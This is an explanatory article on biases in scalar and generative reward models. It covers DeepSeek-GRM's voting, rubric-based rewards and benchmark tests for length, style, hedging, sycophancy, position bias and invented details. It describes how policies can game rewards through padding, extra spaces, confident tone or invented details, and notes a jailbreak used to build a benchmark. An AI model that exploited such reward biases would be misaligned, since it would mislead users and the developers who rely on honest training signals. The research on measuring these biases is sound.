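Voting means running the model several times and adding up each response's scores. This makes the scores finer, because one run allows only 10 values, while the total of 32 runs can be any whole number from 32 to 320. Liu and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.5 for voting, which makes the principles vary from run to run. They argue that each principle represents one perspective on quality, so more principles may give a more accurate overall judgement.

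The filter, called the meta reward model, is a scalar model that takes the query, the responses, and one set of principles with its critique, and estimates how likely the judgement is to be correct. In training, a judgement counts as correct if its scores rank the labelled best response first. The training examples include outputs from DeepSeek-GRM, so that the filter learns from the kind of text it will assess. It rates all k runs, and by default only the top-rated half count towards the vote.

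Four invented runs on the egg question show how these steps fit together:

| Run | Order shown | Main principle | A | B | C | Meta score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | correct time | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | C, A, B | thoroughness | 6 | 8 | 2 | −2.1 |
| 3 | B, C, A | correct time | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | B, A, C | suitability for a beginner | 7 | 7 | 4 | −0.6 |
| Total of all runs | | | 30 | 24 | 11 | |
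| Total of runs 1 and 3 | | | 17 | 9 | 5 | |

Response A wins either way, but the filter widens its lead over B because it drops the run that rewarded thoroughness.

Liu and colleagues give an example with two short JavaScript programs, only one of which computes the requested sequence correctly. In the first run, DeepSeek-GRM reported a mistake in both programs and scored each 8. In the next two runs, with the programs in reverse order, it identified the correct one and scored the pair 9 to 5 and 10 to 7. The correct program won the vote with a total score of 27 to 20. The meta reward model had rated the first run at −15.8 and the other two at 1.3 and 1.7, so using its ratings to discard the first run would have been correct.

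### What voting cannot remove

Voting works well against errors that differ from run to run. It doesn't help with an error that every run shares. Suppose response A is truly better than response B by 0.3 points, but the model has a bias of 0.5 points in favour of B, perhaps because B is longer. Random variation between runs adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference in scores. In one run, the difference is

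score(A) − score(B) = 0.3 − 0.5 + noise = −0.2 + noise

Averaging k independent runs leaves the −0.2 unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√k. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability of choosing A is

P(A wins) = Φ(−0.2 · √k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding scores, as DeepSeek-GRM does, gives the same winner as averaging them.

| Number of runs | A wins, with the shared bias | A wins, without the bias |
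|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 62% |
| 8 | 29% | 80% |
| 32 | 13% | 96% |
| 128 | 1% | 99.97% |

With one run, A, the better response, wins 42% of the time because noise often hides the model's bias against it. With a vote over 32 runs, A wins only 13% of the time, because voting reduces the noise but doesn't remove the bias.

If the bias were 0.2 instead of 0.5, A would still have a small advantage, and 32 runs would raise its chance of winning from 54% to 71%. Voting helps only if the true difference in quality is larger than the bias. On a benchmark where most differences are large, voting can improve overall accuracy while making close comparisons less accurate. An improvement from voting is therefore weak evidence that a model has little bias.

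This also limits what shuffling and varied principles can do. Shuffling turns positional bias into noise, which averaging can reduce. Length can't be shuffled, since a long response is long in every run. Varied principles help if their errors offset each other. But if one run in four stresses thoroughness and gives B two extra points, B's average bonus is 0.5 points, the same bias as in the calculation, and more runs only bring the average closer to that figure.

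The meta reward model removes runs instead of averaging them, so it can reduce a bias that the runs share, which voting can't. For example, it could give low ratings to runs that stress thoroughness if those runs tend to be wrong. However, it is trained on the same kind of preference labels as DeepSeek-GRM, so it is unlikely to catch a bias in those labels. It also makes errors of its own. Keeping only the top-rated run out of 32 gave lower overall accuracy than keeping 16, possibly because a single run can't average out noise, or because picking the top-rated critique exploits the meta reward model's errors, as best-of-n does with any reward model.

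### Generative rewards in later training systems

Liu and colleagues left the use of DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work. They noted that generative models are too slow for large-scale use during training, although running samples in parallel limits the delay. They suggested, among other things, writing and storing the principles in advance, so that the system would only have to produce critiques later.

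DeepSeek's next reports describe using generative reward models to train its main language models. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company used rule-based rewards, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language for reasoning and agent tasks (those that require using tools over several steps). For general tasks, it used a generative reward model and gave each prompt its own rubrics, or lists of evaluation criteria. It also used rubrics to score some of the training data for web-search tasks. The description doesn't identify the generative reward model as DeepSeek-GRM.

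DeepSeek-GRM generates its principles after processing the responses, so a response with elaborate headings may lead it to add a principle about presentation. If the rubric is instead written from the prompt alone and stored with it, the responses can't influence the criteria. But a fault in a stored rubric affects the score of every response to that prompt throughout training, and voting can't remove this kind of shared bias.

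Rubrics have become a common source of reward for long answers that no rule can check. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to research questions with search tools and write long answers, scores answers against a weighted list of criteria for each question. It argues that concrete criteria make the score less susceptible to the judge's biases. This is plausible for a criterion such as "recommends about six minutes", which leaves the judge little freedom. But if the criterion is "is thorough", a judge biased toward long answers can still reward length.

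Even a precise rubric can leave out what matters. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rubrics written by hand or by simply prompting a model often miss points that require specialist knowledge, and that this distorts the reward. A policy gets no reward for a quality the rubric omits, so training may weaken that quality to improve the listed ones. The paper proposes researching each question before writing its rubric. The model in training can do this research itself, and the rubrics it wrote gave the best overall results in the third round.

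*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and, for tasks that are hard to verify, replaces scalar reward models with the policy itself, which scores its own responses under rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to write and score responses simultaneously. Wu uses the term self-rewarding for the general approach of having a language model critique its own outputs. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) had already used the policy in place of a separate reward model. It reported lower training costs and better results on hard tasks, but only on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

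DeepSeek says V4's approach produces "highly robust scoring" and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. It attributes this to the model using its own reasoning when it judges. Its description of the method includes no measurements of bias to support the claim, and better reasoning would not necessarily remove a preference for a certain tone or length.

The shared network also makes such a preference harder to audit because the judge changes during training. Results from a test at the start may not hold for the judge that scores later responses. If the network tends to write in a confident tone and also scores that tone highly, training could strengthen both tendencies. Generative judges can be hacked in other ways, including by text that influences the written verdict.

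DeepSeek used this method to train specialist models for separate domains. It then trained the final V4 model to match the output probabilities of more than ten such specialists on text that the final model had written. A habit that one specialist learned from a biased reward could therefore pass to the final model, even though this last step doesn't use a reward model's scores.

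## Controlled tests for surface biases in scalar reward models

A scalar reward model outputs a score without an explanation, but it is easy to experiment on because it is fast and always gives the same response the same score. A researcher can change one feature of a response and measure how much the score changes. Such experiments have revealed biases even in models with excellent benchmark results.

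### Three ways to measure a bias

The simplest measure is the correlation between a reward model's scores and a feature such as length, across a large set of existing responses. It needs no new text, but it can't separate the effect of the feature from the effects of whatever correlates with it. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches labelled text for features that predict the labels, found that length and formatting are typical of the rejected responses in one part of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. A reward model that judged every comparison there correctly would therefore tend to score longer responses lower, even if it had no bias against length.

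Correlation can also miss a real bias. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point to the score of every long response, and a prompt has these four responses:

| Response | Length | Quality | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | short | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | short | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | long | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| D | long | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The short and long responses both average 4 points, so the correlation between length and score is zero. The long responses are 1 point worse in quality on average, but the length bonus offsets this. If someone pads response A without changing its quality, its score still rises from 5 to 6. A policy in training can gain the same point by padding.

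A benchmark can instead compare accuracy under different style conditions:

style gap = (accuracy when the right response has the more elaborate style) − (accuracy when the wrong response has it)

A positive gap means that an elaborate style changes some of the verdicts. Each pair has a known right answer, so this measure is less likely than correlation to mix up the effects of style and quality. But like any accuracy figure, it doesn't detect a bias too small to reverse the order of the scores. If every right response in a benchmark is 2 points better than the wrong one, the reward model in the example gets every comparison right in both conditions, so its style gap is zero even though padding still adds a point to the score.

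The third measure is the average change in score between paired responses that differ in only one feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, write it as

R(A) = E[r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)]

where A is the feature and E is the average over prompts and pairs. For padding in the example, R(A) is 1. The result is in points of reward, so it shows directly what a policy could gain from the feature.

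This measure is unreliable if the responses in a pair differ in more than the tested feature, and a language model that lengthens a response may also change its clarity or its facts. The average can hide opposite effects, for instance if lists raise scores for how-to questions and lower them in conversation. A change in score is a fault only if the feature doesn't improve the response, so researchers need a separate judgment of each pair. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares reward models with human judgments, while Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy use another language model as the judge.

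### Length

Fein and colleagues at Stanford tested five reward models for several biases. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B), the best model in Malik and colleagues' main table. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

For the length test, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, 100 times. They kept one wrong solution (184 words on average) and one right solution (171 words) per problem. The same model then rewrote the right solution at two to three times its length, averaging 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the right solution to the wrong one equally often whether the right solution is the original or the longer version.

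| Reward model | Accuracy, right solution concise | Accuracy, right solution verbose | Change in points | Correlation of score and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |

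The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% comes from a preference for long text. The four newer models prefer short text. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated these models' training data to remove the preference for long responses.

A padded correct solution of 477 words may deserve a lower score on a grade-school problem, but the test only requires it to score higher than a wrong solution. AllenAI's model scored the wrong solution above the concise correct one in 19% of cases and above the padded correct one in 44%. The rewriting could also have introduced some mistakes, which would justify part of the increase.

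The last column of the table gives the correlation between score and length on responses in Malik and colleagues' benchmark. It is positive for all five models, including the four that penalise padding. A developer who looked only at the correlation might therefore adjust AllenAI's model to favour short responses, worsening its existing bias towards them.

Correlations also depend on whether responses to different prompts are pooled. Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of 512 general requests. Across the five models, the correlation between score and length had an average magnitude of 0.32 when they pooled all the responses, but only 0.10 when they calculated it separately for each prompt. The pooled figure is larger because responses to some prompts are both longer and higher-scoring. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so the smaller figure is the relevant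 one for it.

### Style against substance

The best-known measurements of the style gap come from RM-Bench, the benchmark by Liu, Yao and colleagues, which has short, detailed and Markdown versions of each response to 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, both correct and incorrect, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising which response came from a stronger model. For maths and code, the researchers sampled many attempts and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, which human annotators confirmed.

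GPT-4o's usual style is detailed and uses Markdown. The researchers had it strip the Markdown from each response to make the second version and summarise that to make the short one. In the chat section, the right responses average 423, 351 and 40 tokens in the three styles. Three right and three wrong versions allow nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
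|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | normal | hard | hard |
| Right, detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Right, Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

The best reward model of 2024 was right in only 46.6% of the hard comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports much better results for its own series:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
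| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

The earlier finding that the best reward models do worse than guessing when style misleads them therefore no longer holds. It is less clear how much the bias itself has shrunk. The newer models also separate right answers from wrong ones much better when the styles match, and a model that scores right answers far above wrong ones makes few mistakes even if its bonus for Markdown is as large as before. Comparing a model's scores for the same answer in different styles would settle this, because it measures the bias directly, which accuracy figures can't do.

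On RM-Bench, Skywork-Llama-8B still has a gap of 10.5 points in favour of elaborate responses, yet it penalised the padded GSM8K solutions. These results are compatible because the tests lengthen responses in different ways. The short version in RM-Bench is a summary, so the longer versions contain more information, and one also adds formatting. The padded GSM8K solutions mostly restate and explain the same steps. The model may reward detail and penalise repetition, and the term "length bias" doesn't distinguish between these effects.

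Some reward models score correctness and verbosity separately, which ought to prevent this confusion. Liu, Yao and colleagues examined one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Its correctness scores separated right from wrong responses on safety questions, but the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily on maths and code.

The RM-Bench paper also tested whether scores on the benchmark predict the quality of a policy trained with the reward model. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench, which has no style controls. The calculation used only four reward models, and the p-value was 0.07, so the result could be due to chance.

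### Doubt and agreement

Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models react to doubt. They used multiple-choice questions from four collections, covering maths, exam subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. A response either stated its answer directly or began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". With this opening on the right answer, accuracy against a plainly stated wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. (The text of the paper writes "22.6%", but its table of results gives the unit as percentage points.)

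Some loss of reward for a hedged right answer is reasonable, but the models penalised hedging much more than that. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged right answer higher than a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the plain one scored higher in most comparisons for 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set.

Another test added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each right answer and recorded which label scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would give its highest score to the high-confidence label on questions it ranks correctly and to the low-confidence label on the others. The correlation between the top-scoring label and whether the model ranked the question correctly was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the best of the five models, and practically zero for DeBERTa. A policy trained with such scores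 gains reward by sounding sure, and this reward depends only weakly on whether the answer is right.

For sycophancy, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions that the reward model ranked correctly without the suggestion, so that following a wrong suggestion couldn't count as sensible deference. The results for doubt and agreement are:

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Follows the user's wrong suggestion | Stays right when the user suggests the right answer |
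|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 58% | 99.6% |

An ideal model would show 0% in the third column and 100% in the fourth. DeBERTa abandoned the right answer on 40% of the questions even when the user suggested that answer, so a large part of its 63% in the third column probably arises because any change to the prompt disrupts its ranking. AllenAI's model almost never abandoned a right answer that the user suggested, so its 58% is much stronger evidence of agreement with the user.

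Sycophancy also varied a lot by subject. Skywork-Llama-8B followed the wrong suggestion on 51% of the maths questions but on only 12% of the general-knowledge questions. An average over subjects would understate the risk for a developer who trains a maths tutor.

### Answer order and familiar style

A scalar model scores one response at a time, so it can't favour whichever response comes first, but the order of options listed in a user's question can affect its scores. Fein and colleagues moved the right option through positions A to D and compared the accuracies. On maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 points for the other four models. On exam questions, it was at most 5.3 points for those four.

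The effect remained when the options appeared in an ordinary sentence without letters. DeBERTa favoured the last option and the newer models the first. Moving the right option from first to last changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24.3 points on maths but made no difference on the mixed reasoning tasks, so a test on one subject is weak evidence of the bias on another.

The last of their tests asks whether reward models favour text that resembles the writing of a particular language model. The researchers first measured how predictable a response y is for language model m:

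s_m(y) = log P_m(y | x) / (length of y in bytes)

They then subtracted the median of the same quantity for nine other language models. The difference is high if the response is more typical of m than of the others. They took each of ten language models in turn as m and correlated this difference with the rewards of 4,800 responses to real user requests.

The correlations were weak on average (mean size between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model), but some were stronger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to text typical of Llama-2-7b-chat, with a correlation of −0.21.

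Fein and colleagues conclude that style contaminates the rewards, but their evidence for this is correlational and therefore weaker than their other results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a much newer model than Llama-2-7b-chat, and text that resembles its output may simply be better. Separating the two explanations would require rewriting the same content in each model's style and scoring both versions.

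### Sound and flawed responses of equal length

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reverses the approach of a padding test by changing the substance of a response while holding its form fixed. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, pairs each sound response with a flawed one of similar length, structure and tone. Most of the 1,203 pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound responses, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each response to introduce a single flaw, such as a fake authority, a missing step in the reasoning or a deleted caveat. Three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed responses are on average 1.01 times as long as the sound ones, so length cannot explain most of the results.

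The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark and cover general requests, with flawed responses that answer a different question or hide a mistake behind polished writing. The researchers tested eight scalar reward models on 967 pairs and also ran the hard comparisons of RM-Bench:

| Reward model | Prefers the sound response | Lowest of 13 categories | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% (fake authority) | 56.9% |
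| InternLM2-1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% (off-topic) | 59.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 71.0% | 43.5% (polished but wrong) | 44.4% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B | 71.8% | 40.0% (deleted caveats) | 50.5% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.2% | 21.4% (deleted caveats) | 53.0% |
| InternLM2-20B | 79.9% | 61.4% (broken reasoning) | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8% | 65.7% (fake authority) | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 60.9% (fake authority) | 54.7% |

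Five of the eight models fell below 50% in at least one category. A result near 50% suggests that a model doesn't detect the flaw, while one far below 50% suggests that the flaw, or something that comes with it, raises the score. The professional categories have only about 69 test pairs each, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the 21.4% and 33.9% are clearly below chance, but the 45.7% could be random variation around 50%.

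In this table, GRM stands for "Generalizable Reward Model", a family of scalar models that Yang and colleagues published in 2024, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) notes. These models are unrelated to DeepSeek-GRM, so the 21.4% is not evidence about DeepSeek's generative model.

Six of the eight models preferred the legal responses that kept their caveats. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B was one of them, at 71.4%, although it had the largest penalty for hedging in the tests by Fein and colleagues. Vague statements of doubt seem to lower its scores, while specific qualifications seem to raise them somewhat, a difference that a test with only one kind of hedge would have missed.

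The table also shows why a single robustness score can mislead. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B did best on RewardHackBench, where form can't help it much, but it was right in only 54.7% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons. (Liu, Bo and colleagues weight those comparisons by the number of prompts in each subject, so their RM-Bench figures are not directly comparable with the 46.6% above.)

### Values inherited from the base model

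A reward model is usually trained from an existing language model, so it may have some preferences before it is trained on preference data. Christian and colleagues looked for such preferences in ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a response to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Length and formatting have almost no influence on the scores of one-word responses. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists classify under agency, such as "success", or under communion, such as "friends".

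Half of the 54 prompts asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half for something bad, such as the worst thing ever. On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

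The same difference exists before any reward training. The formula for π* also works in reverse: for any two language models p and q, the reward that would turn p into q is, up to a constant, proportional to log(q/p). Rare tokens can make this ratio enormous, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by how often the models use the token:

score = ½ · (p + q) · log(q / p)

With Gemma 2 2B as p and Llama 3.2 3B as q, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens for the example prompt. "Love" came second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that the researchers tried.

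They then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In other runs, substantially reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The GRM models of Yang and colleagues still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the language model's original abilities.

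This may not be a bias in the same sense as a bonus for padding, since neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is the correct answer. But the developer didn't choose this preference, the annotators may not share it, and accuracy benchmarks don't reveal it. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from very short responses, and a preference between single words may matter little in a long answer. Christian and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-GRM, but its 27-billion-parameter version starts from Gemma-2-27B, so it could have inherited Gemma's preferences too.

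### Searching for unknown biases

All of these tests start with a feature that someone already suspects. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search for unsuspected features. For a given topic, their system collects responses from several language models, scores them with the reward model, and has a language model suggest features that the higher-scoring responses share. Other language models then rewrite responses with and without each feature, and the system measures the average change in reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also compares the two versions. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but Claude chooses the version with the feature less than 50% of the time.

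The system keeps the most promising features, has a language model propose variations, and repeats. One chain of variations on Skywork-Llama-8B began with typing errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40 points. Doubled words lowered it by 0.76. But extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91 and triple spaces by 0.41, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The researchers later found that extra spaces also raised the reward on most conversational topics that called for plain text.

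A search of 20 topics found 17 candidate biases in seven of them, including ending a response with "Hope this helps!" and quoting a named official without a source. On new prompts, 10 of the 17 held up for both the reward model and the judge.

To follow up on that last candidate, the researchers wrote prompts about events that never happened and compared responses with and without subtle invented details. The details raised Skywork-Llama-8B's score by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge preferred the responses with invented details only 16% of the time. This bias is more serious than triple spacing, partly because a policy can exploit it more easily. Language models already invent details fairly often and almost never triple their spaces.

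The search can't find a bias that the judge shares, and its failure to find any on 13 topics doesn't show that the reward model is unbiased on them. Preferences also depend on the topic. Of seven formatting features, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured only bold type on a broad mix of prompts, but on how-to questions it strongly favoured lists too.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to each feature proposed as an explanation for a reward model's preference. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring response of a pair, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. When GPT-4o proposed the features, only 35% to 38% passed in both directions, depending on the reward model. Explainer models trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures, but plausible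 explanations still need to be tested experimentally before anyone relies on them.

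## Biases of reward models that write out their judgements

A generative reward model, often called a judge, generates a written explanation for its scores. A developer can read the explanation and notice, for example, that it credits a response for citing a source that doesn't exist. But the explanation protects against bias toward surface features only if it affects the score and doesn't contain the same bias.

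### The case for written criteria

A scalar model can lower its training loss by using any feature that predicts the labels. A reward model that scores a fixed list of criteria has fewer features to use. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a model from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, a public document that describes how they should behave. They turned it into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored each response on these criteria, and a program combined the scores:

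reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

Here s₁ is the score on the first criterion and w₁ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had the same language model rank responses with the constitution as a guide, then fitted the formula to those rankings.

With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the language model, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Anyone who reads the list of weights can see this fault, and the researchers could correct it by changing one number. When they penalised sycophancy more heavily, the resulting policies' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. This also held for a kind of text left out of training.

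In another experiment, the policy had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers flipped some of the preference labels in favour of the stereotype. Flipping more labels made the recommendations more stereotyped under ordinary neural reward models, but barely changed them under the rubric. The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently because of their gender, but none that records which gender benefits, so its weights can't easily encode a preference for the stereotype.

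These experiments put little optimisation pressure on the reward model. For each prompt, the researchers trained the policy to imitate the highest-scoring response from a fixed pool, which gives the policy far fewer chances to find the reward model's errors than reinforcement learning does. Gaebler and colleagues cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) for the finding that policies can exploit rubric rewards when trained to maximise them. The scores on the separate criteria also come from a language model, which might rate longer answers as clearer.

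Written judgements also let developers sample several critiques and combine their scores, as DeepSeek-GRM does by voting, but this removes only errors that vary between critiques.

### When the reasons don't decide the score

In the rubric method, a program calculates the reward from the scores on the criteria alone. DeepSeek-GRM instead writes its final scores itself, so it could criticise a response for a factual mistake and still give that response the higher score.

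Swapping the order of two responses is a simple way to find verdicts that don't follow from the responses' merits. If a judge prefers whichever response comes first, its critique will favour response A in one order and response B in the other. Both critiques may sound convincing, but at least one supports the wrong response. Zhou, Huang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology measured this effect for several judges in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026). Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose language model, was right on 86.4% of pairs when the better response came first. After the swap, 45.8% of these correct verdicts became wrong. Random variation between runs can explain some of the changes, but much of the original accuracy evidently came from the order.

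Judges also retain biases from the language model they are built on. In the rubric experiment, the sycophancy weight was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, although all three ranked responses under the same constitution. The written principles evidently didn't override whatever made Gemma's rankings favour agreement. This evidence is indirect, because each weight in a formula with 89 related criteria also depends on the other 88.

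### Twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, that tests both generative judges and scalar reward models, which they call discriminative judges. It separates biases from errors of judgement. For example, a judge that accepts "the square root of 36 is 7" because it can't do the arithmetic has made an error, while one that accepts it because of the answer's confident tone is biased.

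The benchmark covers 12 biases in four groups:

- **Superficial quality:** length, authority (citing sources), beauty (attractive formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment (emotional tone) and concreteness (specific figures and technical terms).
- **Context:** bandwagon (a claim that most people prefer one response) and superficial reflection (a phrase that makes the second response look like a correction of the first).
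- **Presentation:** position.
- **Diversity:** gender and race.

For each bias, the researchers drew 500 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which people had marked the better response. To test superficial qualities, they had Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrite both responses, adding the quality being tested to the worse one and removing or weakening it in the better one. The rewrite was meant to keep the content the same. For the two context biases, the researchers left the responses unchanged and either added a statement that most people prefer the worse response, or put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the better response and the worse one. For position, they moved the worse response to first place. For gender and race, they put a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of the better response.

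Another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, then chose the better response in each rewritten pair and each pair with identity sentences. The researchers discarded every pair on which it disagreed with the original human label, which left 4,504 pairs across the 12 biases. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining rewritten pairs and found that 95 contained the intended feature and 97 kept the original order of quality.

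The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

rate = (verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it) / (verdicts that were right before it)

The table gives this rate in percent for five general-purpose language models acting as judges and for two scalar models, Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B, both from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Lower is better. Scalar models score each response alone, so the context and position tests don't apply to them.

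| Bias | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.2 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 | 41.2 | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| Authority | 3.1 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 12.9 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Beauty | 22.1 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 22.4 | 20.4 | 22.2 |
| Assertiveness | 5.9 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 17.7 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Sycophancy | 8.1 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 13.7 | 10.5 |
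| Sentiment | 5.5 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Concreteness | 1.7 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 12.5 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Gender | 10.3 | 8.9 | 18.9 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 15.2 | 19.0 |
| Race | 12.7 | 13.7 | 25.5 | 16.9 | 29.5 | 21.1 | 18.0 |
| Average of these nine | 8.5 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 9.1 | 20.8 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Bandwagon | 19.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 22.6 | 21.7 | – | – |
| Superficial reflection | 11.9 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 7.1 | – | – |
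| Position | 9.6 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 25.4 | 45.8 | – | – |

The averages weight each bias by its number of pairs. The overall figures that Zhou and colleagues publish cover 12 biases for generative judges but only nine for scalar models, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

On the nine shared biases, the Skywork models fall between the better and the worse generative judges. They are less swayed by length, authority and assertiveness than DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, although those two reason extensively before they answer. A longer wrong response changed o4-mini's correct verdicts about twice as often as Skywork-Llama-8B's. The Skywork models are more swayed by attractive formatting than DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and more swayed by race and gender than Claude.

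Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning makes generative judges less biased. The table supports this for position bias among the general-purpose models, where the three reasoning models have rates below 10%, compared with 25.4% for Kimi-K2 and 45.8% for Qwen3-8B. But Kimi-K2, which the researchers don't class as a reasoning model, has a lower average on the nine shared biases than DeepSeek-R1 or o4-mini. Claude's good results may therefore come from something other than its reasoning.

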